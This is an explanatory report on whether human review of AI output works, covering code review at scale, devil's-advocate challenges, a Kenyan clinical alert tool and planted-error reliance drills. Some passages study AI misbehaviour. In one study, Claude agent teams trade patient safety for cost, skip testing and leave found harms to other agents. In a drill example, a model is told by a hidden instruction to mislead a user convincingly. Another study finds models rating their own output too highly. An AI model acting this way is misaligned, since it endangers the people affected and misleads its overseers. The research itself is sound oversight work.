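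As reported, the reset required extra reviews based on which system an engineer was changing, not on whether AI had helped. This has two advantages over the rule Amazon denies making. It doesn't rely on engineers to disclose their use of AI, and it limits the extra reviews to the systems where a mistake would do the most damage. It is unclear whether the reset prevented any outages or how much it slowed engineers down.

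### Twice the code, the same amount of careful review

A senior engineer's approval is only useful if the engineer has time to read the change. The best evidence on this comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a 28-month study of an unnamed software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted into the company's software.

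A study by He and colleagues covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. The average active developer opened 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. How much of the increase AI caused is less certain. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they found that developers opened about 1.5 times as many pull requests after they started using AI as before. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and AI may or may not have caused it.

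The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, partly because more people were writing code. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of code each reviewer had to read probably more than doubled.

The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that a person reviewed and commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Because the number of pull requests also grew, the table below converts these percentages into rough counts for every 100 pull requests in early 2025 and the 310 that replaced them.

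| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 100 |

Reviewers were writing comments on more pull requests in total, but only because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if each reviewer had a fixed amount of careful attention to give. If so, the share of pull requests that get it should be

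share reviewed carefully = careful reviews per reviewer ÷ pull requests per reviewer

If the number of careful reviews stays the same, doubling the load halves their share. Half of 39% is 19.5%, close to the 21% that He and colleagues observed.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. But developers probably didn't start writing twice as many flawless changes just as their reviewers got busier. He and colleagues treat these review figures as a description of one company over time, so the figures don't prove that AI caused the decline.

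The company mostly filled the gap with AI reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the period the company began approving some changes automatically. An AI reviewer is separate from the developer who wrote the prompt, but it may share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code. He and colleagues note that researchers have only just begun to evaluate such reviewers.

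### Did less review let more bugs through?

There was no obvious drop in quality. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the software.

The lost reviews may not have been catching much. If half of all changes were already approved without a comment, dropping some of those approvals may have done little harm. The automated reviewers may also have caught errors that people would otherwise have found. In either case, the company got much more code and lost some reviews that were only formalities.

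The other possibility is that the damage hasn't appeared yet. Developers can revert a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault, and fewer people were now looking. Developers also fix many faults with a further change instead of a revert. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. They can't tell whether developers were finally clearing old bugs or repairing new ones. They also had no data on outages, unfixed faults, or how hard the code will be to maintain.

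So the evidence is against a sudden collapse in quality but doesn't rule out a slow decline. The company could learn more by planting known errors in pull requests and counting how many its reviewers catch. Developers also learn how a program works by reviewing each other's code, and about a third of the changes were now going in without a colleague's review. Counting reverts wouldn't show what developers fail to learn as a result. The beginners in Sankaranarayanan's experiment couldn't repair code they had accepted without understanding, and a whole team could end up in that position.

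He and his colleagues consider the company close to a best case for productivity, because it paid for unlimited AI use and had a lot of new code. A company with a tighter budget might produce less extra code and so put less pressure on its reviewers.

### Do people review AI-written code elsewhere?

Open-source projects publish their review records. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines these records for AI-related projects from 224 organisations, and counts a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024, before such traces appeared. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap, so a few very productive people probably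 account for it.

Human review fell most clearly for "fleet operators", people who run many AI agents. In the full set of projects, the share of their pull requests reviewed by a human fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. They were already getting less review than others before they had agents to run. They may be senior developers whom colleagues trust, or people working on projects with nobody else to review their work.

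The rates look worse across GitHub more widely. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did happen. When people took part, they were often giving the agent instructions instead of assessing its work, so a count of review comments would overstate how much human checking took place.

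*On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that maintainers closed most pull requests by people working with AI without an explicit review. Contributors who had written little of a project's existing code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than the project's core members did. When these contributors worked without AI, their changes took longer to be accepted than core members' changes. Newcomers may be using AI for small, safe changes, which would explain some of the difference. Maintainers may also have read some changes before accepting them without recording a review.

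When people do review AI-written code, the review seems to take longer. At the company in He's study, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than others of similar size by the same developer. They also drew about 9% more human comments, though not more rounds of revision. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The studies differ on the number of rounds, but in both, AI code took more effort to review. A company that adopts AI may therefore have more changes to review and need longer for each one.

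Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. But "review" could mean anything from a line-by-line reading to an approval without comment, and the company's statement includes no figures that would show which.

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, concluded that AI was automating some parts of AI research but that people were still involved. Those people might not include a second person who checks the AI's work, because a developer who only tells an agent what to build is also involved. The conclusion may also soon be out of date. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its growing capabilities,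 according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

### Budgeting for the reviewer's time

A company considering a rule like the one attributed to Amazon can estimate how much reviewing it would require. Suppose a senior engineer approves every change four colleagues make and spends 20 minutes on each. At the output of He's company in early 2025, the engineer would review about 85 changes a month, which would take 28 hours. At its output in April 2026, the engineer would review about 177 changes, which would take 59 hours, more than a third of a full-time month. If the engineer still had only 28 hours, each change would get less than ten minutes.

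He and colleagues recommend that companies plan review capacity as carefully as they plan output. They suggest setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and tracking the code that nobody reads any more. The company they studied officially measured success by the number of accepted pull requests, so an approval given without reading the code counted as much as one given after a careful check.

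## Does assigning someone to attack a recommendation help?

A reviewer with ten minutes to read a memo can easily find it sensible and sign it. Red-teaming gives someone the narrower job of finding the strongest case against the recommendation before anyone acts on it. Managers have used versions of this for decades, and it has improved some group decisions. But in experiments with AI, counter-arguments mostly didn't make people more accurate, and a persuasive one can lead them to reject a correct recommendation. The most promising design comes from clinics in Kenya, where an AI tool interrupts only when it detects a likely serious error.

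"Red-teaming" usually has another meaning in AI. Developers red-team a model by trying to make it misbehave, for example by getting it to reveal private data, so they can fix its weaknesses before release. That work may make the model safer, but the head of purchasing can't learn from it whether this memo recommends the right supplier.

### How to attack a memo

An office can appoint a *devil's advocate*, someone who argues against a recommendation whatever they think of it. For example, the head of purchasing names a colleague to read the memo and the bids and then argue against Supplier B at a meeting. The others reply, and the group decides whether to accept the recommendation.

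The psychologist Gary Klein proposed a different exercise, the *premortem*. Everyone imagines that a year has passed and the contract with Supplier B has gone badly wrong. Working alone, each person writes down why it failed. The group then pools the reasons and looks for those it can check or guard against before signing. Nobody has to oppose a colleague, because the exercise takes the failure for granted.

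The office can also ask for a written case for the best alternative. Someone picks the strongest rival, say Supplier C, and uses the same bids to write a memo recommending it. The head of purchasing reads this memo alongside the original recommendation. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gives a short version of this task to an LLM in groups choosing between applicants. The LLM identifies the group's favourite, picks a rival and gives strong reasons for choosing the rival in no more than 75 words. Its instructions forbid inventing facts about the applicants.

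Some of these exercises might be better than others at exposing Supplier B's missing delivery charge. A devil's advocate who attacks the memo's reasoning could overlook it. Someone writing the case for Supplier C has to compare total costs, and would have a good chance of finding it. People doing a premortem could easily suggest that the contract failed because "the invoices were higher than the bid", but somebody would still have to look up why. Researchers don't seem to have tested premortems on AI recommendations, so that is only a guess.

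### Do people discount an objector who is playing a part?

Management research usually compares devil's advocacy with the expert approach, in which staff experts analyse the problem and propose a plan that nobody challenges. This is close to an office with a chatbot. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, a 1984 experiment, describes earlier tests of devil's advocacy as conflicting. After more than 20 years of such research, Valacich and Schwenk gave a more favourable summary in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, reporting that groups did better with a devil's advocate than with the expert approach. Groups also did better than with the expert approach when they used *dialectical inquiry*, in which somebody builds a rival plan on opposing assumptions.

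The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that a devil's advocate could replace somebody who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes how her team tested this with a compensation case. Participants read arguments that seemed to come from other members of their group but were all written by the researchers. Two members agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some groups, another member argued for a high award, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were identical in both versions.

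When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly came up with more support for the view they already held. In a follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) counted the solutions people produced, rated their quality, and varied whether people knew what the devil's advocate really believed. Sincere dissent worked better than any version of the devil's advocate role. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending.

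These experiments measured people's thoughts and ideas, not whether they reached the right decision. A devil's advocate who makes people think of more reasons for a correct recommendation does no harm. Still, the experiments suggest that an office should look for real disagreement before assigning someone to disagree. If several people pick a supplier before they see the memo, the head of purchasing can ask whoever picked Supplier C to argue for it.

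### A chatbot as devil's advocate

People who play devil's advocate may also worry that their colleagues will stop accepting them, a problem an LLM doesn't have. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested whether an LLM could take over the role. They hoped it would also seem more sincere. That is debatable, since an LLM told to disagree is playing a part too.

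Groups recruited online predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member first made a prediction alone, then saw the prediction of an AI called RiskComp and discussed the case with the others. A majority of the members' final votes determined the group's prediction. In some groups, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 acted as devil's advocate, arguing against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's majority view. It either asked critical questions at the start or took part in the whole discussion.

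| GPT-3.5 argued against | Questions at the start only | Took part throughout |
|---|---|---|
| RiskComp's prediction | Slightly less underreliance, only marginally significant | More appropriate reliance |
| The group's majority | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The majority may have been the wrong target, because a majority can be right to disagree with the AI. Groups that debated with the GPT-3.5 that challenged RiskComp made the best decisions. They also gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings, much as the people in Buçinca's meal experiment disliked the steps that helped them.

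The improvement was mainly on defendants who resembled those RiskComp was trained on. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately left Black defendants with few previous crimes out of the training data, and RiskComp was right about only 48% of them, compared with 66% of defendants overall. The debate helped least on these cases, where groups had the most to gain from doubting the AI.

Later studies looked at junior members of a group, who may not dare to disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant said an LLM devil's advocate had made them feel less alone in their opinion. But juniors described its effect on decisions as subtle, and one thought it wasn't worth the mental energy if the outcome was the same.

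*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares two ways for GPT-4o to support a junior member who disagrees with the group. GPT-4o either wrote its own counter-arguments or reworded objections that the junior member sent it privately, so that nobody else knew where they came from. GPT-4o's own arguments broadened the discussion and improved the atmosphere. The reworded objections were sincere, but they often left participants feeling less safe and less satisfied. An office probably can't get honest dissent from junior staff just by having a chatbot pass on their views anonymously.

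### Showing people both sides

A gentler approach is to give people the arguments for and against and let them decide. Recchia and colleagues tried this in research on *scalable oversight*, which looks for ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In their first experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. Those who only chatted with it got 69% right. Those who also saw its arguments for both answers got 73%, which was no better than the 75% GPT-3.5 got on its own.

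The main experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) gave people far more time. Each of the 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the freelancers also got six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check each answer.

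The people with the checking questions got 73% right and the others got 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so about 1,700 hours of research left them no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Many had looked for something that contradicted GPT-4, found nothing and took that as evidence that it was right. One said, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

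Poor checking questions were part of the problem. Experts reviewed the questions for the 12 answers GPT-4 got wrong, and thought that on average only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. This fits the earlier evidence that a question helps when it points to the mistake. But a model that could reliably write such questions about its own mistakes might have avoided those mistakes when it first answered.

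The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed going further and dropping the recommendation altogether. In his *evaluative AI*, the system gives evidence for and against each option, and people choose which evidence to look at. To test it, Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. They knew 20 facts about each stranger, such as age and whether they had a degree. A person's score was the average of

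(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the estimated probability and *o* is 1 if the stranger earned more than the median and 0 if not. Lower is better. Somebody who says 80% and is right scores 0.04, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| What people saw | Average score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI's estimate only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
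| AI's estimate and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence only if they clicked for it (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

Evaluative AI scored lowest. The differences in score could all be due to chance, but there is no sign that it helped. Over a third of the people who had to click for the evidence didn't do so for every stranger. The evidence only listed which facts had pushed the AI's estimate up or down, and didn't give an argument that people could test. Kornowicz describes an earlier experiment by Le and colleagues in which a similar system improved decisions about house prices without taking people longer. That system showed some of the evidence automatically.

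Naming a rival answer isn't enough either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gave people questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence, along with the model's two likeliest answers and a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, which is about what GPT-5-mini scored alone. They improved by 17.4 percentage points where the model's answer was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which could be chance. They tended to choose the answer listed first, even when the second was right. An office that asks for a case for Supplier C might therefore let the head of purchasing read it before the memo, at least sometimes.

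### When the recommendation was right

A devil's advocate has to object to every recommendation, including the sound ones. Suppose that people would otherwise accept everything, and that the AI is right with probability *q*. Let *a* be the share of wrong recommendations that the objections get people to correct, and *b* the share of right ones that they get people to abandon. The objections prevent more mistakes than they cause only if (1 − *q*) × *a* is greater than *q* × *b*, which means

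*a* / *b* > *q* / (1 − *q*)

| Share of recommendations that are right | An objection to a wrong one must succeed at least this many times as often as an objection to a right one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 66% | 1.9 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |

If accepting a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as abandoning a right one, the required ratio is a fifth as large. Even so, the more accurate the AI is, the better people have to be at telling good objections from bad ones. RiskComp was right about 66% of the time, so it was fairly easy to challenge correctly. A devil's advocate that helped those groups could do harm in an office whose chatbot is right 95% of the time.

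LLMs can argue well for either side, so there is little reason to expect a high ratio from them. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who got no feedback were persuaded about as often by an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer as by one that always argued for the right one, which would put the ratio near 1. This is only a rough guide, because those participants weren't weighing an objection against another AI's recommendation.

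Second opinions have a similar drawback. In 2024, Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin reported that people who always saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones. It made no difference whether the opinion came from another person or another AI. When people could choose when to ask a peer, overreliance sometimes fell without their rejecting more right recommendations. The checking questions in the GPT-4 experiment did worse. Recchia and colleagues found that people given these questions moved less towards GPT-4's answer than people without them when it was right, and just as far towards it when it was wrong.

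An office can get a higher share of useful objections by insisting on ones that somebody can check. The head of purchasing can find out in a minute whether it is true that "Page 14 of B's bid lists delivery separately, and the memo leaves it out", whereas "Supplier B may prove unreliable" sounds equally plausible whether or not the memo is right. The challenger should also be free to report finding nothing wrong.

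### A tool that interrupts only at likely errors

Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, built a challenger that usually has no objection. *Clinical officers*, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, treat most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks their decisions during each visit:

1. The officer fills in part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, and moves on to the next part.
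2. The system sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, with a summary of the relevant guidelines.
3. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green shows a tick. Yellow shows a bell that the officer can ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.
4. The officer changes the entry or leaves it. After a change, the tool checks again.

The red window is a forcing step that officers see only when the AI flags a possible serious problem. Penda had to adjust the threshold repeatedly, because too many alerts might lead officers to ignore them. Timing also mattered. In early tests, the check ran when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. A purchasing office would have the same problem if the objection came after someone had told Supplier B it had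 won.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is the primary report on the tool. About half of the officers in each of 15 clinics got the tool, in effect at random, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Outside physicians, who didn't know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff helped write the paper.

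The alerts alone did little in the first month, when officers who could see them left almost as many red alerts unresolved as the tool would have shown to officers without it. Penda then began coaching officers and telling them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the comparison group. But the coaching and comparisons also gave officers a reason to make the alerts go away, and the physicians could only rate what the officers had written, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

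A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes as better when officers had the tool. The tool cost four cents per patient, and the median visit took 11 minutes with or without it.

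An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged 918 to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought 716 of these responses were unjustified. Since most of the alerts were sound, officers must have erred more often by ignoring good advice than by being persuaded by bad objections. Following an alert could make a big difference. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) about a child who "would have just gone home" without the alert, and whose diagnosis a specialist later confirmed.

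The danger is clearer with an earlier version of the tool, which gave advice on any visit when the officer clicked a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which officers had used this version.

| | Visits |
|---|---|
| The AI gave potentially harmful advice | 115 |
| The officer adopted it, at least in part | 67 |
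| The AI's advice led the officer to reduce a risk in the original notes | 118 |

The tool reduced more risks than it introduced, though this count weights mild and severe risks equally. The bad advice harmed no patients. But officers followed more than half of the harmful suggestions, while the tool led them to reduce only about a fifth of the risks already in their notes. Clicking for advice may make people more inclined to accept it.

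AI Consult challenges a person's decision, while the purchasing office wants to challenge an AI's, but AI Consult's threshold for raising a challenge would carry over. If nine memos in ten are sound, a devil's advocate who attacks all of them will be wrong nine times in ten, and staff will learn to stop listening.

### Can one model check another?

A check by GPT-4o costs a few cents, so an office may want a second chatbot to attack the first one's memo, and this can work. In *DEBATE* (2024), several LLM agents scored pieces of writing together, and one was instructed to criticise the others. The system clearly outperformed earlier methods on two standard tests.

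Models may rate their own work too highly. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that LLMs gave their own texts higher scores than other texts that people considered equally good. The Kenyan study may contain an example. Korom and colleagues had both physicians and two OpenAI models rate the visits. Treatment errors fell by 13% in the physicians' ratings, and by 19% and 22% in the models' ratings. The models may have overrated notes that another OpenAI model had influenced. Or the physicians' ratings may have been noisier, which would make a real difference look smaller. Pairs of physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

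Models also make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 LLMs in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time. This raises *s* in the earlier calculation of what gets past two checkers, where *s* is the share of one checker's misses that the other also misses. A model from a different company, working from the bids and not just the memo, should share fewer of the first one's misses. In Litvak's test of AI reviewers, several systems together found many more planted errors than the best one did alone, which supports this.

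*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines a further problem with teams of AI agents, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either one agent wrote the program alone, or a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents.

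The teams mostly chose savings. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's programs. With two less capable models, the gap was five points or less. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a model's ability didn't predict how its teams would behave.

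Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the same problem that nurses raise about double checks. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to see that it was missing patients. When they did see it, they were more likely to explain it away or leave it to another agent. The difference between single agents and teams shrank by 84% after controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

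Having the agents check each other did not reliably help. The researchers tried partners, peers and the manager as reviewers, with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole program. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety and should fix any problem it saw didn't reliably help either. Making one programmer the safety lead, with the power to change any file, helped more, although results varied between models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

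The lead and the programmers who shared responsibility had much the same instructions. The main difference seems to be that the lead had nobody else to leave the problem to. The experiment measured a choice between two goals, so it doesn't show that a lead would catch more factual errors, and other companies' models may behave differently. But an office could easily build a similar team, with one agent to extract the prices, another to read the contract terms and a third to write the memo. If each agent only reviews another's work, checking the delivery charge may be nobody's job. The office would do better to make one agent or person responsible for the total cost and let them reopen any part of the work.

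## How can an organisation tell whether its review works?

An office that has made someone responsible for the total cost in a memo still needs to know how often that person catches a wrong total. Most organisations have only signatures, override counts and timings, which don't measure this. An office can estimate it by planting known errors in the memos, or by having two people check the same memos separately and comparing what they find.

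### What the usual records leave out

A signature doesn't show that a review works. Sullivan & Cromwell had training records, a written policy and a citation check, but invented cases still reached the judge.

The *override rate*, the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject, looks more informative. But it mixes three unknowns:

override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects (the catch rate), and *f* is the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects by mistake. The organisation sees only the total. Each of these made-up reviewers rejects 30 outputs in 1,000:

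| | Wrong outputs | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, accurate AI | 30 | 28 | 2 | 93% |
| Hurried reviewer, weaker AI | 100 | 25 | 5 | 25% |
| Reviewer who rejects at random, weaker AI | 100 | 3 | 27 | 3% |

A low override rate could mean that the AI's output is good or that reviewers aren't reading it. A high rate doesn't prove that they are reading carefully either, particularly if they know that a manager is watching the figure.

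Review times can reveal reviews that were too short. Somebody who approved a 40-page memo in 20 seconds didn't read it. But a long time may only mean that the file was left open, and even real effort can achieve little. The freelancers in Recchia's study researched each question for about 20 minutes and were no more accurate than GPT-4 alone.

### Why people miss rare errors

Airport security screeners look at X-ray images of bags all day and almost never see a bomb. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, cite research showing that people detect a smaller share of threats when threats are rare. This happens because, after hundreds of harmless bags, a screener needs stronger evidence before calling something a threat, and may pass a faint shape that would have looked suspicious in a training exercise.

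In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that people searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

Reviewers of AI output have a further reason to relax as the AI improves. They perceive a lower chance of error, *p* in the first section's inequality, so a check that used to be worth the effort no longer is. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, calls this an accuracy-trust paradox, in which accuracy increases trust, and people who trust automation more are less likely to notice when it fails.

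A better AI can leave an office better off even if the checker becomes complacent. Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 memos wrong and the checker catches 70, so 30 wrong memos get through. A new model gets only 10 wrong, but the checker has become complacent and catches 4, so 6 get through. The checking is now worth much less, however. At 20 minutes a memo, the office used to spend about five hours checking for each error caught, and now spends about 83.

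### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose testing staff with deliberate mistakes. In a *reliance drill*, an investigator secretly puts a mistake into the AI's output and waits to see whether the user reports it. They describe five steps:

1. Choose the mistake. It should be serious enough to matter but not so obvious that anyone would see it.
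2. Assess the risk, and decide whether to run the drill during real work or in a training exercise.
3. Run the drill.
4. Look for harm afterwards, starting with whether anyone acted on the false output.
5. Respond to the people who missed it, with a warning at first and a course if they keep missing errors. If many people fail, change the process or stop using the AI.

The investigator can edit the output by hand or tell the model to lie. In one example, GPT-4o mini usually answers a question about a heart sound correctly, naming a hole between two chambers of the heart. When given a hidden instruction to mislead the user convincingly, it names a narrowed valve instead and gives a reason.

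The main scenario is a hospital where AI drafts doctors' emails to patients. About one draft in a thousand contains a small medical falsehood. If a doctor tries to send one of these drafts, the system can hold it back and flag the doctor as possibly overreliant on the AI.

At that rate, a doctor who sends 50 emails a day would get a drill about once every 20 working days, so the hospital would need years to learn much about any one person. A hundred such doctors would get about five drills a day between them, so the hospital could measure a whole department quite quickly.

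A planted false diagnosis could kill someone during an emergency, so Hunter and colleagues suggest that managers choose when to run drills, or that doctors can suspend them. For nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a dedicated training environment. They also worry that staff may become anxious about being tricked, reject good advice, or turn to a chatbot that the employer doesn't monitor. An office would also need to list every planted error, so that someone removes each one before the memo goes into the files and an analyst reuses its figures.

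Hunter and colleagues call someone overreliant only if that person would have solved the problem better without the AI, so a failed drill doesn't always show overreliance in their sense. An analyst who has never bought freight might miss a delivery charge with or without a chatbot's memo. To tell whether the memo caused the miss, the office would have to give some analysts the same bids without the memo.

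Nobody seems to have published results from drills on an organisation's own staff. Hunter and colleagues report none, but they outline a trial with at least 150 medical students. One group would answer difficult questions alone, another with AI advice, and a third with the same advice plus one or two planted errors and feedback on whether they caught them. Comparing the last two groups would show whether drills reduce overreliance and whether they also make people reject good advice.

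They liken drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to employees, which have a longer record. That record is discouraging for drills as a teaching method. Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training employees after they fell for a fake email didn't make them more resistant, and may have made them more susceptible. Drills could still be a good way to measure how well review works, even if they turn out to teach reviewers little.

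The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as a similar option in *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI. As worded, the misleading information goes to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI. That would test whether reviewers stand by an objection rather than whether they notice a mistake.

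### Forty planted errors

Suppose the purchasing office plants 40 errors over a year and its checkers catch 28. The catch rate is 70%, but luck plays a part in a sample this small. A standard formula for the 95% interval, Wilson's, is

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

where *p* is now the observed catch rate, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96. For 28 out of 40, the interval runs from about 55% to 82%.

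| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 28 of 40 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| 112 of 160 | 70% | 62% to 77% |

Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many errors, so it is hard to tell whether a change has worked. If the office introduces a forcing step and its checkers catch 32 of the next 40 errors, the catch rate rises by ten points, but a rough interval for the difference runs from a 9-point fall to a 29-point rise.

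The office can also use the catch rate to estimate how many errors it misses. If the checkers found 21 genuine errors in the same year, the true number was probably around 21 / 0.7 = 30, so they missed about nine. The total would be about 26 if the catch rate were 82%, and about 38 if it were 55%.

All of this assumes that people catch planted errors about as often as real ones. The average could hide a serious weakness:

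| Kind of error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 20 | 18 |
| Invented source | 10 | 9 |
| Missing cost | 10 | 1 |

If half of the chatbot's real mistakes are missing costs, these checkers catch about 50% of its mistakes, not 70%. Wrong figures are easier to plant than convincing omissions, and an office that plants mostly wrong figures for that reason will probably overestimate how many mistakes its checkers catch.

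The office should also count how many sound memos its checkers reject. Somebody who rejects everything would catch all 40 planted errors.

### What airports learned from fake bombs

Airports already do something similar on a large scale. *Threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener reports it, and screeners get frequent feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. Many countries require this system. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

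Hit rates are usually high. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite studies that found rates of about 80% and 90%, and they found 88% at the European airport they examined. These figures don't show that the fakes make screeners better at finding real bombs. The case for that is mostly indirect. Rare threats are easy to miss, so seeing threats more often should help, and feedback tends to motivate people.

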